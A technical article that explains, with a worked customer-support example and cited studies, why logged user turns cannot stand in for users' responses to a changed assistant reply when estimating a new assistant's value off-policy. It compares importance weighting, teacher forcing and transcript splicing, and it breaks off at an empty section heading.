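# Why logged user turns cannot serve as counterfactual continuations of a changed assistant reply

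## Logged sessions, policies and the value to be estimated

Off-policy evaluation uses records produced by one decision rule to estimate how well a different rule would perform. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where a decision rule is called a "policy". *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2016) lists robotics, marketing, medicine and public policy as fields that need such estimates, because trying out a new rule there is too expensive or puts someone at risk. An assistant built on a language model is also a policy, since it takes the conversation so far and produces a reply. A company can therefore try to use archived conversations with its old assistant to estimate how a new version would perform.

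The reasons for not testing the new version on real users are practical. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) calls live experiments prohibitively expensive and points to the risk of exposing real users to an unvalidated assistant. *OTROPE* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate language models from logs, has the same motivation. A company that can afford a live test assigns each user at random to one assistant or the other and compares the averages. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, show that randomly assigning whole policies is enough to measure the difference between them, provided each policy stays the same throughout the trial. Off-policy evaluation is meant to estimate the same difference from logged data, without a trial.

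In a conversation, the user's second message responds to the assistant's first reply. If the new assistant would have replied differently, the logs don't show what the user would have said next. Single questions and answers don't have this problem.

### Sessions and policies

A session is one whole conversation. The notation follows *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for training assistants on conversations of several turns. The user opens with x_1, the assistant replies with y_1, the user answers with x_2, and so on. Each reply counts as a single action, however long it is. The history h_t = (x_1, y_1, ..., x_t) is everything said before reply y_t.

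A policy π assigns a probability π(y_t | h_t) to each possible reply y_t given the history h_t. The logging policy π_b (many papers call it the behaviour policy) is the assistant that produced the archive, and the target policy π_e is the new assistant. T(x_{t+1} | h_t, y_t) is the probability of the next user turn given the history and the reply. T must be a distribution because two people may answer the same transcript differently.

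A session earns a reward R, such as 1 if the user's problem is solved and 0 if not. The value V(π) is the expected reward when every reply comes from π and users respond to those replies. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) sets up dialogue evaluation this way, with the human as the reinforcement learning environment and a score only at the end of the conversation.

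The probability of a whole session is then a product in which user terms and policy terms alternate. With p(x_1) for the probability of the opening message, a session with two replies has probability

P_π(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2) = p(x_1) · π(y_1 | h_1) · T(x_2 | h_1, y_1) · π(y_2 | h_2)

Longer sessions add further pairs of factors. Changing the assistant replaces every π but leaves p and T unchanged. In Tennenholtz and colleagues' statement of the condition, user behaviour depends only on the history, not on the assistant's later actions. The change does affect how often each history occurs. For example, an assistant that asks clearer questions will have more conversations in which the user has answered them.

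### A missing order

One small example illustrates every estimator. A user tells a shop's assistant that an order has not arrived. The assistant can send reply A, which asks for the order number, or reply B, which apologises and adds a link. The user then either gives the number (N) or complains (F). After A, users give the number with probability 0.9 and complain with probability 0.1. After B, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The assistant's second reply is either C, which looks up the order, or D, which escalates the case to a human.

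Looking up the order always succeeds once the user has given the number. Escalating after a complaint succeeds half the time. The other two combinations always fail.

The logging policy sends A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, then picks C or D with equal probability, whatever the user said. The target policy sends A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, then always sends C after N and D after F. Every session has the same opening message, so p(x_1) = 1 and the product has three factors left.

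| Session | Expected reward | Probability under logging policy | Probability under target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, N, C | 1 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72 |
| A, N, D | 0 | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.09 | 0 |
| A, F, C | 0 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0 |
| A, F, D | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.08 |
| B, N, C | 1 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.04 |
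| B, N, D | 0 | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0 |
| B, F, C | 0 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32 | 0 |
| B, F, D | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.32 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.16 |

Multiplying each probability by its reward and adding up gives the true values:

V(π_b) = 0.09 + 0.005 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.335

V(π_e) = 0.72 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.88

A real analyst does not have such a table. They can compute the 0.335 from the log as the average reward of the logged sessions, but they must estimate the 0.88 without knowing the user probabilities behind it (0.9 after A, 0.2 after B).

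### Potential user turns

Statisticians describe the missing part of the log with potential outcomes. Before the assistant replies, each possible reply y has its own possible user turn, written x_{t+1}(y). In the example, a user has two possible turns, x_2(A) and x_2(B). If the assistant sends B and the user complains, the log shows x_2(B) = F, and x_2(A) is never observed. Copying the F into a transcript after reply A (a spliced transcript) would use x_2(B) in place of x_2(A).

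The number of unobserved outcomes grows exponentially with the number of turns in a session. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati et al., 2020) defines a potential state and reward for every possible sequence of actions, but the data show only one of these sequences. Two possible replies at each of ten turns give 1,024 sequences, and an assistant that writes free text has far more than two possible replies at each turn.

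A potential turn is specific to a reply and the conversation before it. Fresh and Shin give the example of a chatbot that tells someone it understands their concern. The sentence comes across as sincere validation after a long respectful exchange, but as patronising after a string of dismissive answers. They therefore index potential outcomes by the history and the message together, and T includes the history h_t for the same reason.

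### This user, or users like this one

What this particular user would have said to the other reply is a much harder question than the one off-policy evaluation has to answer, and answering it from any log requires extra assumptions.

Here are two populations of users, sorted by how they would respond to each of the two first replies:

| | Number after A and after B | Number after A only | Number after B only | Complaint after both |
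|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Population 2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 |

In both populations, 90% of users give the number after A and 20% after B, as in the running example. A user who gave the number after B would certainly also have given it after A in population 1, but in population 2 the chance is one half. Even a perfectly randomised experiment can't distinguish the populations, because each user receives only one first reply. Each policy still has the same value in both populations, 0.335 for the logging policy and 0.88 for the target policy, because its value depends only on the 90% and 20% rates.

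Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, state the general rule that randomisation gives the separate distribution of each potential outcome, but not their joint distribution. The separate distributions are enough to estimate average effects, but questions about individuals require the joint distribution. In their example, a treatment raises survival from 40% to 60%. It may have saved 20% of patients and harmed nobody, or saved 50% and killed 30%.

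Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, met the same obstacle in reinforcement learning. They wanted to show doctors the individual patient records in which a new treatment policy would have changed the outcome, but found that models with identical transition probabilities gave different answers for the same record. They could get a single answer only by adding an assumption that no data can test. That assumption may be acceptable for choosing cases to review, but estimating a value doesn't require it.

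A value is an average over all users who share a history, as *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out. To estimate it, the analyst needs the distribution of answers to A among users with that history, not the missing answer x_2(A) of each user who received B. Other sessions, in which the assistant sent A, provide information about that distribution.

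### Consistency, sequential ignorability and overlap

Whether those other sessions can be used as substitutes depends on three assumptions, which epidemiologists developed for treatments that doctors adjust over time. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace them to a 1986 paper by Robins. They illustrate his approach with HIV patients, for whom a drug decision is followed by a measurement of immune cells, another drug decision, and then survival or death. The order example follows the same sequence, with assistant replies in place of drug decisions and the user's answer in place of the measurement.

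Robins imagined a trial that randomises both treatments but lets the probability of the second depend on the first treatment and on the measurement. From such data, one can obtain the outcome under any fixed plan by dropping the treatment terms from the joint probability. For the plan "A, then C whatever the user says", the remaining terms give 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. To evaluate a policy, one replaces the terms of π_b with those of π_e.

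**Consistency** means that if the logged reply is y_t = y, then the logged next turn is x_{t+1} = x_{t+1}(y). The user's recorded response is the one they would have given if the target policy had sent the same reply. This can fail if the recorded text leaves out a button that appeared next to the reply, or if the new assistant takes half a minute to produce the same sentence. Fresh and Shin add that the policy must stay fixed, since an assistant that carries over what it learned from earlier users is a slightly different policy in each session.

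**Sequential ignorability.** Given the history h_t, the logging policy's choice of y_t is independent of all the potential user turns and rewards that could follow:

y_t ⊥ {x_{t+1}(y), all later potential turns and rewards} | h_t, for every reply y

This condition means that the logging policy acted only on recorded information and chance. Human agents often violate it. Zhang, Mullainathan and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2020), in *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies*, studied a crisis counselling service, where a counsellor may well sound more positive with a congenial client who is also easier to satisfy. Positive language would then correlate with good outcomes that it did not cause.

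Software can also break the assumption if the assistant reads something that the log leaves out. Suppose half of the shop's users are calm and half upset. Calm users give the number with probability 1 after A and 0.4 after B, while upset users give it with probability 0.8 after A and 0 after B. The averages are still 0.9 and 0.2. Now suppose the old assistant could see an unlogged account note and sent A to 40% of calm users and no upset users. It would still send A in 20% of sessions, but the log would show the number after A in every case and after B in 15% of cases, and nothing in the log would look wrong. *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations (2020)* states that the assumption is not testable in practice, and Namkoong and colleagues show that when hidden information affects every decision, the bias can grow exponentially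 with the number of decisions.

Fresh and Shin think sequential ignorability is unlikely to hold in conversations, because a person's traits shape the history that leads to the next message. This objection is fair where a human writes the replies or the analyst keeps only a summary of the history, but it is weaker for an assistant that reads only the transcript. Patient and impatient users do end up with different histories, but given the same history, such an assistant chooses its reply in the same way for both, so its choice reveals nothing further about who they are. If the log contains everything the assistant read, sequential ignorability holds by construction. Their other concern still applies, because almost every history in a real log is unique, which leaves few sessions to compare.

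**Overlap.** Every reply that the target policy may give must have had some chance under the logging policy:

π_b(y | h_t) > 0 whenever π_e(y | h_t) > 0, at every history that the target policy can reach

*A Formal Treatment of Sequential Ignorability (2013)* works through the extreme case, in which the old regime never treats and the new one always does. The equivalent here is a logging policy that never sends A. The log would then contain no answers to A, so the 0.9 could be any number from 0 to 1. Even if C and D work as well after A as after B, the target policy's value could be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.92.

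The running example satisfies all three assumptions by design, so any error in a later estimate of 0.88 must come from the estimator or from having too few sessions.

### The importance ratio

Under these assumptions a simple correction works for a single turn. The importance ratio of a logged reply is its probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the logging policy:

ρ_t = π_e(y_t | h_t) / π_b(y_t | h_t)

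For the first reply in the example, A has ratio 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 and B has ratio 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Cut the session off after the user's answer, and count 1 if the user gave the order number. In 1,000 logged sessions with exactly the expected proportions, 200 users received A, of whom 180 gave the number, and 800 received B, of whom 160 did. The plain average is 340 / 1,000 = 0.34, which is correct for the logging policy. Weighting each session by its ratio gives

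(180 × 4 + 160 × 0.25) / 1,000 = 760 / 1,000 = 0.76

The target policy would in fact get the number with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76.

The agreement follows from the weighting. A reply y and an answer x occur together in the log with probability π_b(y | h_1) · T(x | h_1, y). Multiplying by the ratio π_e(y | h_1) / π_b(y | h_1) cancels π_b and leaves π_e(y | h_1) · T(x | h_1, y), the probability of the same exchange under the target policy. The user term T is the same in both products, so the analyst doesn't need to know it. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same cancellation for agents that browse websites or run code, where the environment's responses take the place of the user's. For a whole session, the analyst multiplies the ratios of successive replies into a cumulative weight. Each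 user turn still follows the logged reply it answered, and only the weight of the session changes.

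## Placing a logged user turn after a new reply

Weighting leaves logged sessions intact, but many teams use a method that looks simpler. They keep the user's messages from a logged session, replace the old assistant's replies with the new assistant's, and grade the resulting transcript. Engineers often call this shadow replay. A practitioner's blog post, *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation*, describes a team whose new model won only 47% of such comparisons with the old one, although it had ranked clearly higher in the vendor's tests. The team almost reverted to the old model. An anecdote can't establish that the new model was better, but the post identifies a real fault in the test, which is that every user message after the first was written in reply to the old model.

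### The argument and the objections to it

1. A logged user turn x_{t+1} is a draw from T(· | h_t, y_t), the distribution of responses to the logged reply.
2. Users respond to what they are told, so T(· | h_t, y) changes with the reply y.
3. The new policy's reply y′_t differs from the logged reply y_t.
4. So x_{t+1} is not a draw from T(· | h_t, y′_t), the distribution of responses to the new reply.

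A logged user turn depends on both the user and the reply, and the log doesn't separate the two. Someone who complained might have done so whatever the assistant wrote, or may have been reacting to that particular reply. In population 1 above, 87.5% of the users who complained after reply B would have given their order number after reply A, and in population 2 all of them would have.

A stronger objection is that users pursue their own goals and mostly say what they came to say. Replaying logged inputs does work for some problems. For example, a cloud operator who decides which server should host a virtual machine has no direct effect on the requests that arrive next. *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs* (Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues, 2022) shows that an analyst can replay such a log to evaluate any policy if the inputs are independent of the agent's actions and the analyst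 knows how the rest of the system works. The opening message of a conversation meets the first condition, and the user's goal may too, since the customer wanted the parcel before the assistant wrote anything. The second message does not, because it depends on both the goal and the reply. To replay the goal instead of the message, the analyst would have to know how a person with that goal reacts to each reply, which is the unknown T again. Some users do ignore the assistant, but their share has to be measured.

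The third objection is that the user's logged answer should still be usable when the two replies mean the same thing, as with "Could you send me your order number?" and "What's your order number?" Reusing it is exactly correct only if T(· | h_t, y_t) and T(· | h_t, y′_t) are equal, meaning that both replies have the same effect on users, whatever their wording. Let d be the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of user turns. With rewards between 0 and 1, one misplaced turn can shift the value by at most d. These errors can accumulate, and ten turns that are each off by 0.02 can shift the value by up to 0.18. In the order example, the distance between the responses to A and to B is 0.7.

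Since nobody knows d, people measure the similarity of the texts instead. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces how earlier messages influence an assistant's later ones, replays recorded conversations this way. It generates four candidates for each reply and keeps the one most similar to the recorded reply. On one dataset, where the user reacts to the assistant's commitments, it uses the recorded reply if the similarity is below 0.50. This may be good enough for tracing influence, but it has two problems for estimating a value. First, very similar texts can have very different effects, as with "Your refund has been approved" and "Your refund has not been approved." Second, a reply selected for its resemblance to the log is no longer a draw from the target policy, so the test would evaluate an assistant that is more like the old one.

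### A clarifying question that nobody answers

Suppose a user writes that their printer won't print. The old assistant told them to switch it off and on again, and they answered, "Did that, same thing." The assistant then told them to take out the ink cartridge and push it back in, and they wrote, "That fixed it, thanks!"

The new assistant instead asks whether the display shows an error code. A real user would probably have read out the code or said that there wasn't one. In the spliced transcript, the user says, "Did that, same thing." The new assistant still has no error code, and the user seems to have ignored its question. It may ask again, and the grader may mark it down for repeating itself. It may take "same thing" to mean that the code hasn't changed. It may even suggest switching the printer off and on, which this user has already tried. Whatever it writes, the next message is "That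 fixed it, thanks!", and a grader that looks for satisfied users will credit the new assistant with a repair it never suggested.

*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from a standard dataset of booking dialogues. The new system asks which area of town the user wants to eat in, but the logged reply is "Expensive would be great", because the original system had asked about price.

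Deleting user turns that don't fit the new reply does not solve the problem, because a turn can be plausible on its own and still occur too often. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) used scripted users, who also cannot react to replies, and checked all 750 user turns for ones that didn't follow sensibly. In one flagged case, the user asked for help with planning a trip after the model had already refused. Real people do ask again after a refusal, but it is unclear how often. In the order example, a complaint after a request for the order number looks natural, so a coherence check would not remove it, even though users complain at that point 66% of the time in the spliced transcripts and only 10% of the time in real conversations.

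### The distribution of spliced transcripts

The 66% comes from averaging over the replies of the old assistant. The spliced transcript keeps the user's answer x_2 and drops the logged reply that produced it, so the answer has the distribution

T_b(x_2 | x_1) = Σ_y π_b(y | x_1) · T(x_2 | x_1, y)

In the example, these are the overall rates in the log: 0.34 for the order number and 0.66 for a complaint. A spliced transcript with new replies y′_1 and y′_2 then has probability

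P_splice(x_1, y′_1, x_2, y′_2) = p(x_1) · π_e(y′_1 | x_1) · T_b(x_2 | x_1) · π_e(y′_2 | x_1, y′_1, x_2)

In a real session under the target policy, x_2 follows T(x_2 | x_1, y′_1) instead of T_b(x_2 | x_1). T_b does not depend on the new reply y′_1, so in a spliced session the new reply and the user's answer are independent given the opening message. The logged users were answering the old assistant and never saw the new replies. For sessions with n user turns, P_splice is the probability of the sequence x_1, ..., x_n in the log, multiplied by π_e(y′_t | x_1, y′_1, ..., x_t) for each new reply.

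The spliced transcripts don't follow the logging policy's distribution, because their replies come from π_e. They follow the target policy's distribution only if T_b equals T for every reply that the target policy gives, which happens if users don't react to replies or if both policies always send the same one. T_b and T can differ even when the logging policy is tested on its own log. If the logging policy in the example writes a new first reply to each user, A followed by the order number appears in 0.2 × 0.34 = 6.8% of the spliced transcripts, compared with 18% of the logged ones.

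For the target policy, the sessions that can occur are these:

| Session | Expected reward | Probability when spliced | True probability under target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, N, C | 1 | 0.8 × 0.34 = 0.272 | 0.72 |
| A, F, D | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.528 | 0.08 |
| B, N, C | 1 | 0.2 × 0.34 = 0.068 | 0.04 |
| B, F, D | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.66 = 0.132 | 0.16 |

The logged reward belongs to the logged session, so someone has to grade the spliced transcripts afresh. Even a perfect grader, who knows exactly how often each ending succeeds, gets

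0.272 + 0.264 + 0.068 + 0.066 = 0.67

The true value is 0.88, and collecting more sessions narrows the confidence interval without correcting the error in the estimate. With 100 sessions, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.58 to 0.76, and with 10,000 from 0.66 to 0.68. An analyst who looked only at the width of the interval would trust the larger study more, even though its upper limit is further from the true value.

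### Three ways to replay a log

Published evaluations reuse logged conversations in three ways, and only one of them puts a logged user turn after a new reply.

The evaluator cuts a logged conversation off after a user message, deletes the rest, and has the new assistant write the next reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI to forecast how often new models would misbehave, in a study that analysed about 1.3 million conversations. Every user turn left in the transcript follows the reply it answered, and the new reply comes last, so no user turn is treated as a response to the new reply. The evaluator would make that mistake only by using the deleted user message to grade the new reply, for example by counting the user's "thanks!" in its favour.

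The old assistant did create the history, however. In its account of how it protects users' well-being, Anthropic describes having newer Claude models continue real conversations that older models had sometimes handled badly. It explains that this tests whether a model can recover, not how well it would do from the start.

In some evaluations, the new assistant writes a reply at every turn, but the evaluator replaces it with the logged one before moving on, so the conversation history contains only logged replies. Machine learning researchers call this teacher forcing. *CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) uses it to test whether models call the right software functions during a conversation, because it isolates what a model does at each turn. *OmniAssistBench* (2026) uses it to keep early mistakes from affecting later answers.

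The model's input never contains a mismatched turn. The mistake comes afterwards, if the evaluator joins the new replies into one conversation or treats their combined score as the value of a session. The score for the second reply depends on a user turn that answered the old assistant's first reply, not the new assistant's. In the order example, the target policy's second replies earn 0.67 on the logged histories, which is the correct value of a hybrid assistant that uses the old policy for the first reply and the new one for the second. Splicing gives the same figure here only because the second reply and the reward depend solely on the user's answer.

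Logged replies can also change how the new assistant writes. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Borrowed Histories*, took five long role-playing conversations and rewrote only the character's side, making one better version and one worse version of each. Four models then continued each version. The better histories raised the models' scores by about 0.21 on a five-point scale, and the worse ones lowered them by about 0.13. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) found a more dangerous kind of imitation, in which models that saw real controllers volunteer wind and pressure readings did the same but made up the numbers.

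Splicing combines the assistant's new replies with the logged user turns. The opening message is valid, and so is each later user turn as long as every reply before it matches the log. After the first reply that differs, no further logged user turn is valid, even if a later reply happens to match, because the user in the log was responding to a different history.

*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) shows how placing logged questions after new replies affects models that answer questions about a text. A logged user asks for a band's first song, gets a title, and then asks, "How did it fare?" If the new model replies that it can't answer the first question, the "it" in the user's second question refers to nothing.

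Li and colleagues also found some evidence in favour of splicing. They had people talk to four models and judge the answers. Tests that placed logged user turns after each model's own replies ranked all four models in the same order as the human judgements, while tests that kept the logged replies as history swapped the two weakest. A spliced test can therefore rank systems correctly even though its scores are not valid estimates of value. It measured the gaps between models less accurately. The top two were four points apart in the spliced test, but people judged nearly the same share of their answers correct (87.8% and 87.9%).

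### Which policies gain from the error

Take all policies that choose the right second reply, C after N and D after F, and let a be the probability that they open with A. A user who receives A brings an average reward of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and a user who receives B brings 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The true value is therefore 0.6 + 0.35a. Splicing assigns 0.67 to every one of these policies:

| Probability of opening with A | True value | Spliced estimate | Error |
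|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.67 | +0.07 |
| 0.2 (as in the log) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.8 (the target policy) | 0.88 | 0.67 | −0.21 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 | −0.28 |

The estimate is right only for a policy that opens with A as often as the old assistant did. A company usually tests a new version because it hopes users will respond better to it. If they do, splicing hides the improvement, and it hides more of it the further the new version departs from the old one.

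Incoherent transcripts add to the disadvantage by confusing both the assistant and the grader. One of the booking systems that Cheng and colleagues tested completed 85.4% of its tasks with logged user turns and 91.0% with a simulated user who reacted to it. The system that did best with logged turns also did not do best with the simulated user. The simulator may have been too cooperative, so the mismatch may not explain the whole 5.6-point difference. *AMemGym* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, compared each system's own conversations with ones that GPT-4.1 had held. Using GPT-4.1's conversations distorted the results of specialised memory agents more than those of plain language models. This is probably because plain models converse much like one another, which fits the idea that logged conversations distort a system's results less when it resembles the system that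 produced them.

But the error can also favour a policy that is very different from the old one and much worse. Suppose the old assistant always opens with A and then chooses the wrong second reply 10% of the time, whatever the user says. Its value is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. A new assistant always opens with B and never gets the second reply wrong. Its true value is 0.6, because most of its users would complain instead of giving their order number. In the log, though, 90% of users gave the number, because the old assistant had asked for it. Splicing places those answers after the new assistant's opening and estimates its value at 0.95, so the company would switch to the worse assistant expecting an improvement.

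Using simulated users, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *TurnFlow* that borrowed user turns pulled a model's result towards that of the model that had originally received them. They paired models so that one passed a scenario and the other failed it when the user reacted to each of them normally. Then they gave one model the frozen user turns from the other's conversation. Turns from the model that had passed turned 45.8% of the failures into passes, and turns from the model that had failed turned 54.2% of the passes into failures. Logged turns therefore underrate a new assistant where the old one failed and overrate it where the old one succeeded. Random variation explains little of this, because replaying a model's own earlier user turns changed only 3.6% of the verdicts.

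## How far user turns depend on the reply before them

The damage from splicing depends on how strongly users react to the assistant's replies. Someone working through a list of vocabulary questions may hardly react, while someone fixing a program with the assistant's help reacts to almost every reply. Researchers have estimated this dependence in several ways, and their figures are not interchangeable.

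### Questions that no longer make sense

The most direct way to check this dependence is to put new replies into old conversations and reread the user turns. Li and colleagues did this with QuAC, a dataset in which one person asks about a text they can't see and another person answers from it. In 100 conversations, they replaced the human answers with those of ExCorD, the best of their four models. This made 23% of the logged questions invalid.

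In 44.0% of the invalid questions, a word such as "it" no longer referred to anything. Another 39.1% didn't fit the conversation. For example, the human had answered that the preacher Billy Graham caught mumps, and the questioner then asked whether he retired after the diagnosis. The model's answer never mentioned mumps. The remaining 16.9% still made sense but had a different correct answer. In one, "this change in crew" had originally meant one musician's return to a band but now meant another musician's departure.

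The four models date from 2021 or earlier and could only copy their answers out of the text. A current assistant would make fewer mistakes, but the problem would remain, because Li and colleagues found that about half of the missing references arose without any real mistake by the model. Of the questions with missing references, 37.0% followed a different but correct answer to an open question, and 13.6% followed an answer that left out a detail in the original.

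The 23% probably understates the dependence. People hardly ever ask about a diagnosis that nobody has mentioned, so the questions with missing references or no link to the conversation, about 19% of the total, would almost never occur in a real conversation with the model. This puts the total variation distance between the logged questions and real ones at about 0.19 or more. Questions that still make sense can also come up too often, like the complaints in the order example.

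In conversations that Li and colleagues collected between people and four models, the share of questions that the text could not answer varied by model. The 1,446 conversations contained 15,059 questions and covered the same 100 texts for each model. The share was 20.6% for GraphFlow and between 33.2% and 34.6% for the other three models. GraphFlow rarely replied that it couldn't answer, and Li and colleagues think this gave people more to follow up on. A test with fixed questions misses this effect because every model gets the same share of unanswerable questions (20.2% in QuAC).

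### Rewriting the questions

Many invalid questions fail only because of a pronoun, so Li and colleagues tried to repair them automatically. They used a program to work out what the pronouns in each question refer to, once after the original answers and once after the model's. If a pronoun referred to different things in the two cases, they replaced it with the name from the original conversation.

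In a check of 100 conversations, the program found 72% of the invalid questions, and 72% of the questions it flagged were invalid. It correctly rewrote 68% of the invalid questions it flagged, so it repaired about half of all the invalid questions (0.72 × 0.68 = 0.49). One failed rewrite was "Did they arrest Phillip Harvey Spector for doing pulled?"

The first three columns of scores measure word overlap with reference answers, and the last gives the share of answers that people judged correct:

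| Model | Logged answers as history | Own answers, original questions | Own answers, rewritten questions | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 82.6 |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 81.0 |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 87.8 |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 87.9 |

Rewriting changed no score by more than 1.4 points. For each text, Li and colleagues also checked whether the model in each pair that scored higher on the automatic tests was the one human judges preferred. Even with rewriting, the tests and judges agreed less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

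Better rewriting would not solve this, because it changes only the wording of a logged turn. The choice of what to ask still comes from T(· | h_t, y_t), the user's response to the old reply. For example, after a perfect rewrite, the user who asked for a band's first song and got no answer still asks next how "Punch in the Face" fared, though nobody has told them that title. A real user would probably have asked something else.

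### Fixed users and reacting users

Another approach is to score the same assistant with logged user turns and with users who react to it, and to treat the gap as the effect of user turns depending on the assistant's replies. Cheng and colleagues did this with three booking systems and a simulated user. All three scored higher with the simulated user. MTTOD rose from 85.4% to 91.0%, and the other two rose from 79.9% to 86.2% and from 82.8% to 92.0%.

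The spliced dialogues were also less coherent. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real neighbouring turns from random ones. It gave MTTOD's spliced dialogues 83.7 out of 100 and the original dialogues between people 93.1.

The 91.0% is not the true success rate either, because the simulator kept making requests until it had completed every goal on its list, and it was trained on the same dataset as the booking systems. Its dialogues with MTTOD scored 97.1 for coherence, higher than those of real people, which suggests that it was an unusually orderly user.

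Cheng and colleagues then trained MTTOD and the simulator together and rewarded both for success. The success rate rose to 97.1%, but coherence fell to 93.8 and the system produced sentences like "Cote is cb21uf" to give a restaurant's postcode. The rise may come partly from real improvement and partly from the simulator becoming easier to satisfy. Only a test with human users could show how much each contributed.

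A small gap in average pass rates between replayed and reactive user turns would not show that users ignore replies, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. On 200 matched cases, Chen and colleagues measured a pass rate of 35.0% with replayed user turns and 36.5% with a simulated user who reacted to the replies. Yet in the pairs they selected, using turns borrowed from another model overturned about half of the verdicts.

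### What people write to chatbots

Conversations with a general assistant cover far more than bookings and questions about a text. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. After the opening message, about 55% of user messages made a new request, 36% tried again with feedback or clarification, 7% repeated the previous request and 2% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% tried again with feedback. Users in long conversations often still haven't got what they wanted, so they react most to the assistant's replies in these sessions, where splicing also misplaces the most turns.

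*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) also reports frequent reactions, with feedback on the assistant's replies in 485 of 1,000 multi-turn WildChat conversations and 454 of 1,000 from another large collection. According to *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), later user turns often contain negative feedback and rarely contain praise. Splicing therefore carries over complaints about the old assistant's mistakes, which the new one may not have made, with little praise to balance them. The same can happen in training data. Jin and colleagues kept the WildChat users' messages but had a Llama model write new replies between them, so a user's correction may refer to a fault that is no longer there.

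*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a conversation an assistant needs to see. In 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds, 36.4% of user turns were self-contained, meaning that an assistant could answer them without any of the earlier text. A self-contained turn can still be a reaction to the previous reply, so it is not necessarily safe to reuse when that reply changes. "My parcel hasn't arrived, and the order number is 4471" is clear without any context, but in the order example, users give the number far more often after reply A than after reply B. Someone may also move on to a new topic because the last answer satisfied them, when a worse answer would have made them ask again.

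A turn can also refer to the previous reply without being influenced by it. For example, a user who likes very short texts might send "Make it shorter" after any reply. The 36.4% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of turns that the reply did not influence.

### When users ignore the reply

Splicing is valid if the next user turn depends only on the user's own earlier turns:

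T(x_{t+1} | h_t, y_t) = T(x_{t+1} | x_1, ..., x_t)

None of the assistant's replies appear on the right-hand side. A sequence of user turns then has the same probability under every assistant:

P(x_1, ..., x_n) = p(x_1) · T(x_2 | x_1) · ... · T(x_n | x_1, ..., x_{n−1})

Spliced transcripts therefore have the same distribution as real sessions under the target policy. This distribution doesn't depend on the logging policy, so the analyst needs neither the logging policy's probabilities nor overlap between the two policies. If 34% of the shop's users gave their order number whichever opening they received, the spliced estimate of 0.67 would be correct.

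Gao and colleagues state this condition formally for one of the two settings in which they test their training method. In that setting, the user prepares a series of questions before the conversation starts and asks them regardless of what the assistant says. They call the setting simplified and acknowledge its limitations, but it lets them use questions from people instead of a language model. One of their datasets is Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harm, in which people wrote their messages after reading an assistant's replies, so the assumption may well be false for that dataset.

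A test designer can make the condition true by writing the user turns in advance, as in MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark with two-turn conversations. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) lists it and two similar benchmarks as tests with predefined questions. Because the second question was written in advance, it can't be a reaction to some other answer. The score is a valid estimate of how well an assistant serves a user who follows the script, but real users may behave differently. For instance, a script can ask for a simpler explanation after an answer that was already simple.

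### Prepared lists, early exits and "ok"

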